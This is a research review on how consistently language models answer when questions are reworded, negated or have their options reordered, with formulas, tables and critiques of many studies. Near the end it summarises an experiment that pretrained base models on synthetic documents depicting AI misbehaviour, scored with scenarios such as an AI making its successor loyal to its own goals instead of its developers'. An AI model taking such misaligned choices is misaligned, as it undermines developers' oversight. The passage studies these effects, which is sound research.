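For questions of fact, comparing answers with the correct one partly checks consistency. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines consistency as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases both right or both wrong, and counts only pairs with the same correct answer. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. A model that gets every wording of 80% of the problems right and every wording of the rest wrong has 80% accuracy and 100% consistency. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each wording of every problem also has 80% accuracy, but its consistency is only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

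Rewording a question can turn some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and these changes can cancel out in overall accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which covers mostly post-trained models, therefore counts the two kinds of change separately.

Two questions can have the same correct answer without meaning the same thing. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" are both answered by Paris, but a model could know one fact and not the other. Elazar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students in language processing to judge whether pairs of ParaRel sentences were paraphrases, and mixed in pairs that were not. The students' judgments matched the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs. The dataset still uses a loose notion of paraphrase. "Is native to" is close in meaning to "was born in",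 but people sometimes call themselves natives of a place where they grew up but were not born.

Lunardi and colleagues had weaker evidence that their paraphrases, written by GPT-4o mini, kept the meaning of the original questions. The number of different answers rose steadily as they added more wordings, which they took as a sign that the wordings varied in form but not in meaning. But that number can never fall as wordings are added, and a paraphrase that changed the question would increase it too. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of the originals, but poor paraphrases would have the same effect.

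Questions of value have no answer key, so people have to judge whether a rewording keeps the meaning. Two members of Moore and colleagues' team read all the English rewordings and removed only three out of 657 on controversial topics. They decided, for example, that asking whether the government should provide a path to citizenship differs too much from asking whether doing so is its responsibility. Outside readers, who saw sets of rewordings in German, Chinese or Japanese, judged that all the questions in a set asked the same thing in only 69% of cases, though this is better than chance.

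Some of the remaining English rewordings are also doubtful. One set includes questions on whether businesses "should" have the right to refuse service to LGBTQ+ people on religious grounds and whether they "can" refuse, which could be about what the law currently allows. Osman and colleagues' prompts differ even more. Whether a viewpoint is compatible with a model's "usual response tendency" is a question about the model's behaviour, and its answer could differ from the answer to whether the model supports the viewpoint.

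Different questions on the same topic are even less close in meaning. Moore and colleagues' questions about euthanasia ask whether it should be legal and also whether people could misuse it if it were. Many supporters of legalisation would say "yes" to both, but the scoring treats the first "yes" as support and the second as opposition. All four questions about women's rights count "yes" as support. A model that answered "yes" to everything would therefore look perfectly consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia, much like the post-trained Llama 3. The models did lean towards "yes", but overall consistency changed little when Moore and colleagues kept only the questions on which "yes" means support. A general habit of saying "yes" is therefore unlikely to explain the overall results, though it could still affect individual topics.

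When one wording makes a stronger claim than another, the direction of a changed answer can be informative. One set of rewordings asks whether governments "should be allowed" to use censorship for national security, and also whether such censorship "can" be justified. Someone could coherently answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, because they might accept censorship in rare emergencies without wanting to allow it generally. The reverse is much harder to defend, but a flip rate counts both as the same failure.

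## Do base models keep their answer when the options change places?

Swapping the options leaves the question's wording unchanged, so nobody has to judge whether two versions mean the same thing, which is the hardest problem with paraphrases. A model with a stance should pick the same answer under its new letter, but many base models pick the same letter instead.

### One statement in two orders

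Suppose a base model reads a statement and has to choose between "agree" and "disagree". It gives "agree" an answer probability of 0.80 when the prompt prints it as option A, but only 0.24 when the prompt prints it as option B:

| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is "agree", B is "disagree" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A is "disagree", B is "agree" | 0.76 | 0.24 |

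The probability of "agree" averages 0.52 over the two readings, so content moves the answer 0.02 away from an even split. Position moves it 0.28, which is half the gap between the readings.

A researcher who used only the first order would report 80% agreement, which looks like a strong opinion, while one who printed "disagree" first would report 76% disagreement from the same model. Sampling more answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the bias towards A affects every sample. Asking more questions in the same order could make it worse, since the model would seem to agree with everything.

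In log-odds, the two readings are 1.39 and −1.15. Half their sum, 0.12, is the stance, and half their difference, 1.27, is the bias toward A. The bias is larger than the stance, so the model chooses A both times. A is also the first option in both prompts, so the 1.27 combines the effect of the letter with the effect of its position. Huang's design with yes and no can separate these effects.

### Asking models the census questions

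Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first ran this kind of test in 2023. They tested 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The base models among them were GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, MPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 (added later) and GPT-3. The 25 questions came from the American Community Survey and covered topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income.

They began with the order that the census itself uses, and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the k options:

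$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_{a} P(a) \log P(a)$$

This normalised entropy is 0 when one option gets all the probability and 1 when every option gets the same share. Among Americans, it varies a lot between questions. Answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while most people say "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Each base model had roughly the same entropy on both questions, but larger models gave more even answers than smaller ones.

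To find out why, the researchers put the options in every possible order, up to a limit for long lists, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They then calculated each model's preference for the letter A:

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

P̄(A) is the probability of "A" averaged over all the orders. In the example above, A gets 0.80 and 0.76, so the average is 0.78 and the A-bias is 0.28, which is half the gap. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, which tended to give the same letter every time. The researchers suspect that models favor "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. Consistent with this, small models switched to "I" when it replaced "B" as a label.

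This bias can reverse a finding. GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with too many men when the options for sex are in the standard order, and one with too many women when the order is reversed.

When the researchers averaged the answers over all option orders, base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, which means their answers were split almost evenly among the options. Post-trained models varied more between questions, but their answers were also closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

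Census questions are an odd test of opinion because they are about facts, and the prompt doesn't describe the person in question. A model could answer consistently about euthanasia but not about whether "this person" has health insurance. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and about 2,300 from international ones, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. The results were very similar, as they were with eight other versions of the census prompt, including one laid out as an interview.

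### Whose opinions did the models seem to share?

The finding cast doubt on earlier claims about which groups' opinions language models reflect. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' poll answers with those of American social groups. The base models it tested most resembled people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics, and poorly matched people over 65 and the widowed. This might suggest that the first groups had written more of the training data.

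Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that a model that splits its probability evenly will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. In these polls, low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly divided answers among the income, political and religious groups, while older and widowed people gave the least evenly divided answers among the age and marital status groups. Suppose 55% of moderates and 80% of widowed people support a policy. A model that gives "support" a 50% probability is 5 points away from the moderates and 30 from the widowed, even if it has learned nothing about either group.

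The same relationship held for the international polls, where the models seemed closest to the countries with the most divided populations. Differences between models largely disappeared after averaging over the option orders, so they had come mostly from letter and order biases. A ranking of groups by their similarity to a base model is therefore poor evidence about the model's opinions or training data.

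### What an even average can hide

A normalised entropy close to 1 rules out a strong opinion in the averaged answers, but not a mild one. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, and a 55/45 split has an entropy of 0.99.

Averaging probabilities across the two orders can also shrink a real preference. Suppose a model's stance adds 1 to the log-odds of "agree", which alone would give a probability of 0.73, and its bias toward A adds 5 to the log-odds of whichever answer is labelled A. The log-odds of "agree" are then 6 when it is A and −4 when it is B. The corresponding probabilities are 0.998 and 0.018, which average 0.51, much closer to 0.5 than the original 0.73. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the stance's value of 1, provided that the bias is equally strong in both orders.

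This problem mainly affects the small base models, which had the strongest A-bias. Many of the larger ones gave nearly even answers in the census's own order, so averaging did not create that evenness. The evidence that base models lack strong survey opinions is therefore better for the large models than for the small ones.

An average of 0.50 across both option orders can come from a model that has no preference between the options or from one that always gives the same letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show how easily researchers can confuse the two. They gave nine post-trained models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model, 20 in each order. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, so it chose each option half the time and averaged 0.50.

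On 11 of the 18 dilemmas (61%), Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders. The researchers also scored how far its averaged choices lay from an even split, from 0 (even) to 1 (always the same side). It scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter changed with the order, but only 0.34 overall, which can look like a lack of conviction. When the researchers accessed Opus differently and let it reason, the share of dilemmas with a fixed letter fell to 22%. They recommend reporting this share next to any average. An indifferent model would reach about 34% by chance in this design, so a moderate share proves little.

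Chance is less of a problem with a base model, because researchers can read its answer probabilities directly. If the probability of "yes" is 0.50 in both orders, the model leans neither way. A probability that falls from 0.98 to 0.02 when the options change places shows that the model is choosing by the letter and almost nothing else.

When Laubrock averaged the log-odds over both option orders, several base models still separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. Averaging alone therefore can't explain the even answers in the surveys.

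Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that preferences in post-trained models can also remain after the order and labels of the options are balanced. A user writes that a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a harmless or a harmful task, and the text stops just before the result. Each pair of tasks appears in four versions, which vary the order of the tasks and which of them goes with heads. This cancels any preference for the word "heads" or for the first task.

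On a scale from −1 (always the harmful task) to 1 (always the harmless one), the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.66. Most other post-trained models also leaned towards the harmless task. Base models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families stayed near zero at every size, apart from a mild lean in Qwen2.5 72B. Scores near zero don't show that these models lack preferences, because an even split is the correct prediction for a fair coin.

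### Reversed scales in Llama 2

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested base and post-trained versions of the same models on opinions. They took 271 poll questions with three or more options, such as "Essential", "Important, but not essential" and "Not important", and reversed the order. They sampled 50 answers to each version. People who fill in a written survey tend to favour options near the top, and a positive number in the table means a shift that the researchers count as human-like. The unit appears to be percentage points:

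| Llama 2 | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | +24.9 | −9.8 |
| 13B | +45.8 | −9.3 |
| 70B | +5.1 | −0.5 (not significant) |

The two smaller base models shifted far more than their post-trained versions, and in the opposite direction. The exact sizes need caution because the paper's formula, as printed, compares answers for the original last option after the reversal with answers for the original first option before it. The result could therefore partly reflect which of the two options a model prefers.

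Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether the shifts were larger on questions where a model was uncertain, as they are for people. In the 7B and 13B base models, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the shift was −0.85 and −0.78, so the most confident answers tended to shift the most when the options were reversed. This is consistent with the confidence coming from the option's letter rather than its content. The correlation was only −0.12 in the 70B base model and slightly positive in the post-trained versions.

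Post-trained models can also change their answers when the options are reordered. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested a small post-trained model, Phi-3-mini-Instruct, in 2026 and found that reversing the response scale moved its average answer by about 0.20, on a range from 0 to 1.

### Stable scores, unstable answers

More recent base models seem much less sensitive to order, at least on questions with a correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and several sizes of Qwen3. Each model had to choose which of two written responses, A or B, met a list of requirements. The prompt included two solved examples, one with the answer A and one with the answer B.

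Swapping the order of the two responses changed accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points, counting gains and losses alike. The largest change was in Qwen3 14B, whose accuracy fell from 68.5% to 59.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models respond to content rather than position.

For most of the models, we can't tell from these numbers whether they kept their answers. The researchers placed the better response under A or B at random, so a model that always answers "A" would score about 50% both before and after the swap, even though it chose a different response each time. But high accuracy in both orders does guarantee that a model chose the same response on some pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 was wrong on 16.1% of the pairs in one order and 16.7% in the other, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 67.2%. The guaranteed share is 52.3% for Kimi K2 and zero for Gemma 3 4B,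 which scored 46.3% and 47.7%.

An overall rate can stay nearly the same while individual answers change, even when a model doesn't always pick the same letter. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a post-trained model declined to choose a substantive answer. This rate differed by only 0.21 percentage points between using one fixed option order and averaging over three. But on 7.8% of the items, the model switched between declining and answering when the order changed.

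Accuracy and sensitivity to order can also change independently of each other. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four post-trained models 1,140 questions from MMLU and rotated the four options so that each appeared in every position. They calculated the flip rate over items and measured how unevenly correct answers were spread over the positions, using the standard deviation of accuracy across them. The table shows how two different methods changed the results, in percentage points:

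| Change in method | Accuracy | Flip rate over items | Unevenness across positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B reasons before answering | +6.5 | −1.5 (not significant) | −4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini answers before seeing the options | −0.3 (not significant) | −7.6 | −1.6 |

Reasoning made Llama more accurate and almost equally accurate in every position, but more than half of its answers still changed when the options moved. Having GPT-4.1 mini write an answer in its own words before matching it to an option lowered its flip rate from about 20% to 13% but did not make it more accurate.

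Hanna and Feng also replaced the matching step with a program that compares the wording of the free answer with each option. If the model never sees the options, moving them can't affect the result, so the flip rate must be zero. But accuracy fell sharply, because the program often failed to match the answer to the right option. Opinions have no accuracy to check, so readers could easily mistake a low flip rate produced this way for evidence of a stable view.

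### Is a fixed letter a sign of indifference?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more favourably and argues that models use them to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. In one example, the post-trained GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 choice, and across many models this made the choices fit a consistent set of preferences much better.

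In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models, presumably post-trained, on choices between investment portfolios. They found that a portfolio's position affected how strongly a model favoured it, but rarely changed which portfolio the model favoured unless the model was nearly indifferent.

A constant bias towards one letter would explain both results. It would determine the answer only when the model is near indifference and its preference is weaker than the bias. Averaging over both orders would cancel the bias whatever its cause, so the better fit doesn't show that models have learned to use a letter as a signal.

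Buchanan and Foster describe a direct way to measure the pull toward one letter. They print the same portfolio under both letters, so an unbiased model should give each letter 0.50. Researchers could test a base model the same way by printing "agree" as both A and B. If the pull were as strong with identical options as on real questions, the letter alone could account for the pull on real questions.

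The indifference interpretation is least convincing for base models that give the same answer to nearly every question. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did this in Bhatt and Ivanova's reading-comprehension test, but it was hardly indifferent between right and wrong answers, because most of its answers were right once its constant bias toward one answer was subtracted.

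## Do larger and longer-trained models answer more consistently?

Testing larger models does not reliably avoid contradictions, because size affects consistency differently under negation, paraphrase and option reordering. Larger base models from a few years ago did worse than smaller ones on some negation tests. Agreement between paraphrases rises slowly with size, and option order affects answers less in larger models. Much of the gain on paraphrases comes from larger models having learned more facts, so it is weak evidence of greater consistency on questions that have no correct answer.

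### Negation

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave two families of base models, GPT-Neo and OPT, negated facts to complete, such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". Each sentence came with a list of wrong answers, in this case words like "medicine". The researchers took a model's k most probable next words and calculated how much of their combined probability fell on the list:

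$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \, \mathbb{1}[w_i \text{ is on the list}]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}$$

Here c_i is the probability of the word w_i, and the indicator is 1 for a listed word and 0 for any other. The error was below 0.15 for every size of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, but it was lowest for the smallest model and higher for larger ones. OPT followed a similar trend. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

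The measure doesn't quite support this, because it uses only the negated sentence. A small model that hasn't learned what an expectorant is is unlikely to answer "medicine" even without the negation. If a small model gives "medicine" a probability of 0.06 without the negation and 0.05 with it, while a large model gives 0.60 and 0.12, the large model responds far more strongly to "not" but has the higher error.

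A second test provides stronger evidence. When the prompt first stated the fact ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"), the error rose sharply. It rose further when the researchers replaced "expectorant" with a placeholder, so the models were largely repeating a word from the previous sentence. On tasks that required reasoning about negated sentences, model size made almost no difference, and accuracy was mostly below chance.

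*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang et al., 2023) tested four model families on negated two-choice questions. When the prompt gave no hints or examples, larger models did worse in three of the families, including the base model GPT-3. When the prompt included worked examples, larger models did better in all four.

Their explanation is that the task combines two skills, answering the original question and noticing the negation. Let q be a model's accuracy on the original questions and n the share of negated questions on which it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, then

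$$\text{accuracy on negated questions} = nq + (1-n)(1-q)$$

A model that takes the negation into account 20% of the time and has 60% accuracy on the original questions scores 44% on the negated ones. If its accuracy on the original questions rises to 90%, its negated score falls to 26%, because it gives the original answer more reliably when it misses the "not". Higher accuracy on the original questions raises the negated score only if the model takes the negation into account more than half the time. When both rates are 90%, the negated score is 82%. A falling score can therefore result from better knowledge with unchanged sensitivity to negation. Zhang and colleagues made such a fall more likely by drawing their 100 questions from a set on which larger models did better without the negation.

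Newer base models no longer appear insensitive to negation. In the six models of about seven billion parameters in *How Language Models Process Negation*, negation shifted the log-odds in the right direction on at least 95% of prompts, though the models still answered only about half of the negated prompts correctly. These models are close in size to the largest GPT-Neo and OPT models that Truong and colleagues compared, but the two studies used different measures, so it is unclear how much newer models have improved.

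Size is also a poor guide among newer models. In Laubrock's true/false test, the base models OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B are about the same size but had d′ values of 0.80 and 4.54 on negated statements. Pretraining data may matter more here than size. The amount of pretraining matters too, since OLMo 2's accuracy on negated completions first dropped and then recovered as pretraining went on.

### Paraphrase and the problem of accuracy

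Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, repeated Elazar and colleagues' ParaRel test with four sizes of the first LLaMA, all base models. They first removed ambiguous entries, such as the SNES-CD, which the data listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo. They also tested Atlas, a pretrained model that looks up 20 passages from Wikipedia before answering. The last column isn't in their paper but follows from the others:

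| Model | Agreement between wordings | Accuracy | Correct in every wording | Agreement on the remaining facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% | 44% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% | 48% |
| LLaMA 13B | 68% | 70% | 39% | 48% |
| LLaMA 33B | 70% | 75% | 42% | 48% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% | 49% |
| Atlas-base (330M) | 74% | 80% | 42% | 55% |
| Atlas-large (880M) | 77% | 81% | 47% | 57% |

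LLaMA's agreement rose by about one percentage point each time the number of parameters doubled. Looking things up in Wikipedia helped much more than adding parameters. With access to Wikipedia, Atlas-base was more consistent than a LLaMA model almost 200 times its size, but its agreement fell to 60% without that access.

The last column shows where LLaMA's improvement came from. A fact that a model gets right in every wording has an agreement of 100%. Removing these facts leaves the average agreement on all others:

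$$\text{agreement on the rest} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{correct in every wording}}{1 - \text{correct in every wording}}$$

This value barely changes between 7 and 65 billion parameters, so nearly all of the rise in agreement matches a rise in the share of facts that the model gets right however the researchers ask. The set of remaining facts changes with model size, and the facts that drop out of it were probably already the most consistent. The larger models may therefore have become somewhat more consistent on the rest as well, though the table doesn't show this directly.

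Accuracy confounds most comparisons of this kind. A model that has learned that the painter Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh can give that answer however the question is worded. There is no such fact to learn about whether eating meat is wrong. A larger model might still recognise more reliably that two questions about meat mean the same thing, but a ParaRel score can't separate that skill from knowledge. On political posts, where factual knowledge should matter less, Osman and colleagues found a steady improvement with size in only one of four post-trained model families.

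The test itself also limits how high agreement can go. In 12 of the 30 relations, some of the permitted answers overlap, so a model that gives someone's birthplace as Glasgow in one wording and Scotland in another counts as inconsistent, although both can be true. Some patterns, such as "died at Edinburgh", are unnatural English, and these lowered agreement in all the models.

### The same confound in newer models

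More recently, *Same Question, Different Answers* compared six sizes of Qwen3. These appear to be post-trained models, because the researchers ran each one with and without its reasoning mode. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and human readers confirmed that at least 92% of a sample kept the meaning. An answer counts as changed if its grade on the original question differs from the most common grade across the paraphrases. The table shows results for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

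| Qwen3 | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, changed | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.0% | 9.1% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| 1.7B | 1.1% | 21.8% | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| 4B | 1.7% | 20.3% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| 8B | 3.0% | 16.3% | 93.2% | 4.8% |
| 14B | 5.0% | 16.3% | 94.6% | 3.3% |
| 32B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 94.2% | 4.1% |

On the mathematics problems, answers changed less often as accuracy rose, and accuracy and consistency both stopped improving at 14 billion parameters. This matches the LLaMA pattern, because a model that solves almost every problem has few left on which its answers could go from right to wrong.

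On SimpleQA, even the largest model answered almost no questions correctly, and the smallest answered none correctly. Yet the smallest model's grade changed least often, because answers are graded only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that names a different wrong person each time is graded incorrect every time and looks perfectly consistent. From 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of changed grades fell from 21.8% to 15.0%, and higher accuracy can explain little of that. Because nearly all the answers were wrong or missing, the drop must come mainly from larger models being more consistent about whether they attempted an answer. That kind of consistency isn't evidence of a stable view about the subject of the question.

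### How much pretraining does it take?

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens. RoBERTa, like BERT, fills in missing words. The researchers fine-tuned each version on a reasoning task, so these are not strictly base models, but they aren't assistants either. One item describes a woman throwing a bowling ball and concludes that she is getting a strike. The model has to decide whether a further sentence, such as "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first", strengthens or weakens that conclusion.

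The study's measure of consistency, the probability that a model gets two paraphrases both right or both wrong, can be adjusted for accuracy. Let θ be the share of a problem's wordings that a model gets right. Its consistency is

$$P_C = 1 - 2\,\overline{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

where the bar means the average over problems. For a model with overall accuracy A, consistency is lowest when θ equals A for every problem, which gives

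$$P_C^{\min} = 1 - 2A(1-A)$$

This minimum is 50% at an accuracy of 50%, but 90.5% at an accuracy of 95%. A very accurate model is therefore consistent by arithmetic alone. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the wording:

$$\text{share due to wording} = \frac{1 - P_C}{2A(1-A)}$$

The share of variation in correctness due to wording is 0 if rewording never makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, and 1 if consistency is at the minimum possible for the model's accuracy. In the study, RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1% on one dataset, so wording accounted for 38% of the variation. DeBERTa, a related model, had an accuracy of 80.5% and a consistency of 84.1%, so wording accounted for 51%. Lower accuracy therefore explains only part of DeBERTa's lower consistency.

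Accuracy and consistency both kept rising with more pretraining text. Up to about 100 million tokens, consistency rose faster than accuracy would explain, and the share due to wording fell. From there to 30 billion tokens, that share stayed roughly constant, so the further gains in consistency were about what the higher accuracy would produce. The model trained on 1 million tokens was also smaller than the others (45 million parameters against 125 million), so part of the first gain may come from size.

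Developers now train large base models on trillions of tokens, so if these models follow the same pattern, their rapid improvement ends very early in training. This extrapolates a long way from small models and one kind of task. It would fit LLaMA, though, where agreement also rose roughly as knowledge did.

More fine-tuning, by contrast, made models less consistent. Models that had seen at most 5% of the fine-tuning examples gave the same answer to everything, so they were highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. Their consistency fell as they learned to tell the problems apart. Even the adjusted measure can't detect such constant answers. A simple classifier in the same study, which ignored most of the word order, was 100% consistent and 52% accurate, so its share due to wording was 0.

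### Option order

Size has a clearer effect on sensitivity to option order. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' census study, the smaller base models had the strongest preference for the letter A. In Tjuatja and colleagues' test, reversing the options shifted the answers of the largest Llama 2 base model far less than those of the two smaller ones.

Models that appear to be post-trained show a similar difference. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates what models would pay for particular features, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. Differences other than size may contribute, since these are not sizes of a single model.

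Option order may decide fewer answers either because the order bias shrinks or because the model's preferences between the options grow stronger. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The order decides most answers if the model's preferences typically shift the log-odds by 0.5, but few if they typically shift them by 3, even though the bias is the same.

For base models on survey questions, a smaller bias is the more likely explanation. The larger models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study spread their answers almost evenly across the options when these were in the census's own order, which would be odd if strong preferences had overpowered the bias. A large base model can therefore be less sensitive to order than a small one without having stronger opinions.

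### Do preferences become more coherent?

*Utility Engineering* makes a bolder claim about post-trained models, which is that their preferences become more coherent as they become more capable. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Then they tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single ranking, in which each outcome x has an average value m_x and a spread s_x:

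$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{s_{xy}}\right), \qquad s_{xy} = \sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

Φ again turns a position on the standard normal curve into a share. This formula predicted held-out choices better for models with higher MMLU scores. Those models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, while the rate for the largest models was below 1%. A habit of picking one letter can't produce an order with so few cycles after averaging, so this is good evidence that these models rank the outcomes.

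The accuracy problem still applies, however. The list also includes receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Almost everyone would rank these the same way, and a capable model can learn that ranking from text much as it learns a fact. Agreement on such pairs raises the overall fit without showing that the model ranks outcomes stably where people disagree. Analyzing the contested pairs separately would show how much of the trend remains without the obvious ones.

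Critics objected that the order of the options often decided the answers. The researchers interpret such cases as indifference and replied that they are rare in larger models. In a sample of pairs where the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The main trend describes averaged choices, so it doesn't show how consistent a single answer is.

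Among recent models, size seems to matter less. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. All seven appear to be post-trained. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, with 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

A good fit can still leave contradictions that a single ranking doesn't explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with downloadable weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters, apparently post-trained. The models compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking and the same amount of random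 noise affects every item, its choices should satisfy

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij}, p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where p_ij is the probability of choosing i over j. If a model chooses i over j 84% of the time and j over k 60% of the time, it should choose i over k at least 84% of the time. The models broke this rule more than chance would allow in nearly every case. The violations remained significant in all cases when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and option order separately, so neither can be the whole cause.

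This conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less directly than it seems to, because the formula above gives each outcome its own spread, while Chawla and colleagues' rule assumes equal noise. Take three outcomes with average values of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.6, 0.8 and 4. The formula predicts that the first beats the second 84% of the time, the second beats the third 60% of the time, and the first beats the third only 69% of the time. These probabilities break the rule even though they come from a single ranking. A true cycle is stronger evidence of a conflict, because no choice of spreads can produce one. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

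They propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent, and estimate how many each model needs. Size doesn't predict the number well. Gemma 3 12B needed about two rankings for the car dilemmas and one for the jokes, while the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B needed one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for the populations of US cities, which have only one correct order. At least in that case, the extra rankings can't represent competing values and probably reflect different kinds of factual error.

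## Can inconsistency be averaged out or trained away?

Larger models still contradict themselves. To reduce this inconsistency, researchers can ask each question in several versions and average the answers, or train or prompt the model until its answers agree. Averaging leaves the model unchanged but removes only some of the inconsistency. Training can remove more, but the result is no longer the original base model.

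### A score averaged over eight prompts

Tice and colleagues used averaging to test whether discussion of AI in the pretraining text affects how a base model expects an AI to behave. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models. They trained the first on ordinary text and the second on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

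The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Each scenario appeared in eight prompts, using four layouts with the actions in both orders. The misalignment score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over all eight prompts. Across the two orders, the shares of "A" and "B" answers were between 40% and 60% for most prompts.

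On scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text scored 45%. The model trained on text without discussion of AI scored 31%, the one trained with the documents about bad behaviour scored 51%, and the one trained with those about good behaviour scored 9%. Tice and colleagues used the scores to compare training data. Averaging suits that purpose because a prompt effect that is equally strong in all four models largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

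The first model's standard error was 2 percentage points, so its scores on single prompts were typically about 6 points from the average. That spread is small compared with the drop from 45% to 9%. The rise from 45% to 51% is less certain, and it disappeared on scenarios the documents didn't cover, where both models scored 40%.

The check on "A" and "B" can't show that individual answers were stable. Let a be the share of scenarios on which a model answers "A" in both orders, and b the share on which it answers "B" in both. On the rest, it keeps the same action and so gives each letter once. Then

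$$\text{overall share of A} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

A share between 40% and 60% means only that a and b differ by at most 20 percentage points. A model with a and b both at 45% would have a share of exactly 50% and pass, even though it kept its answer on only 10% of the scenarios.

A low misalignment score is better evidence of stability. A scenario where the model picks the same letter in both orders adds one misaligned choice out of two, so the share of such scenarios can't exceed twice the score. At a score of 9%, the model must have chosen the same action in both orders on at least 82% of the scenarios, averaged over the four layouts. At 45%, that minimum is only 10%, so the score could come mostly from scenarios where the model picked the same letter both times.

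### What an average removes and what it leaves

The log-odds of "agree" in one version of a question can be written as

$$L = s + o\,b + w$$

where s is the stance, b is the pull towards the first option, and w is the effect of the particular wording. The sign o is +1 when "agree" comes first and −1 when it comes second. Averaging over both orders removes b, as long as the pull is equally strong in each.

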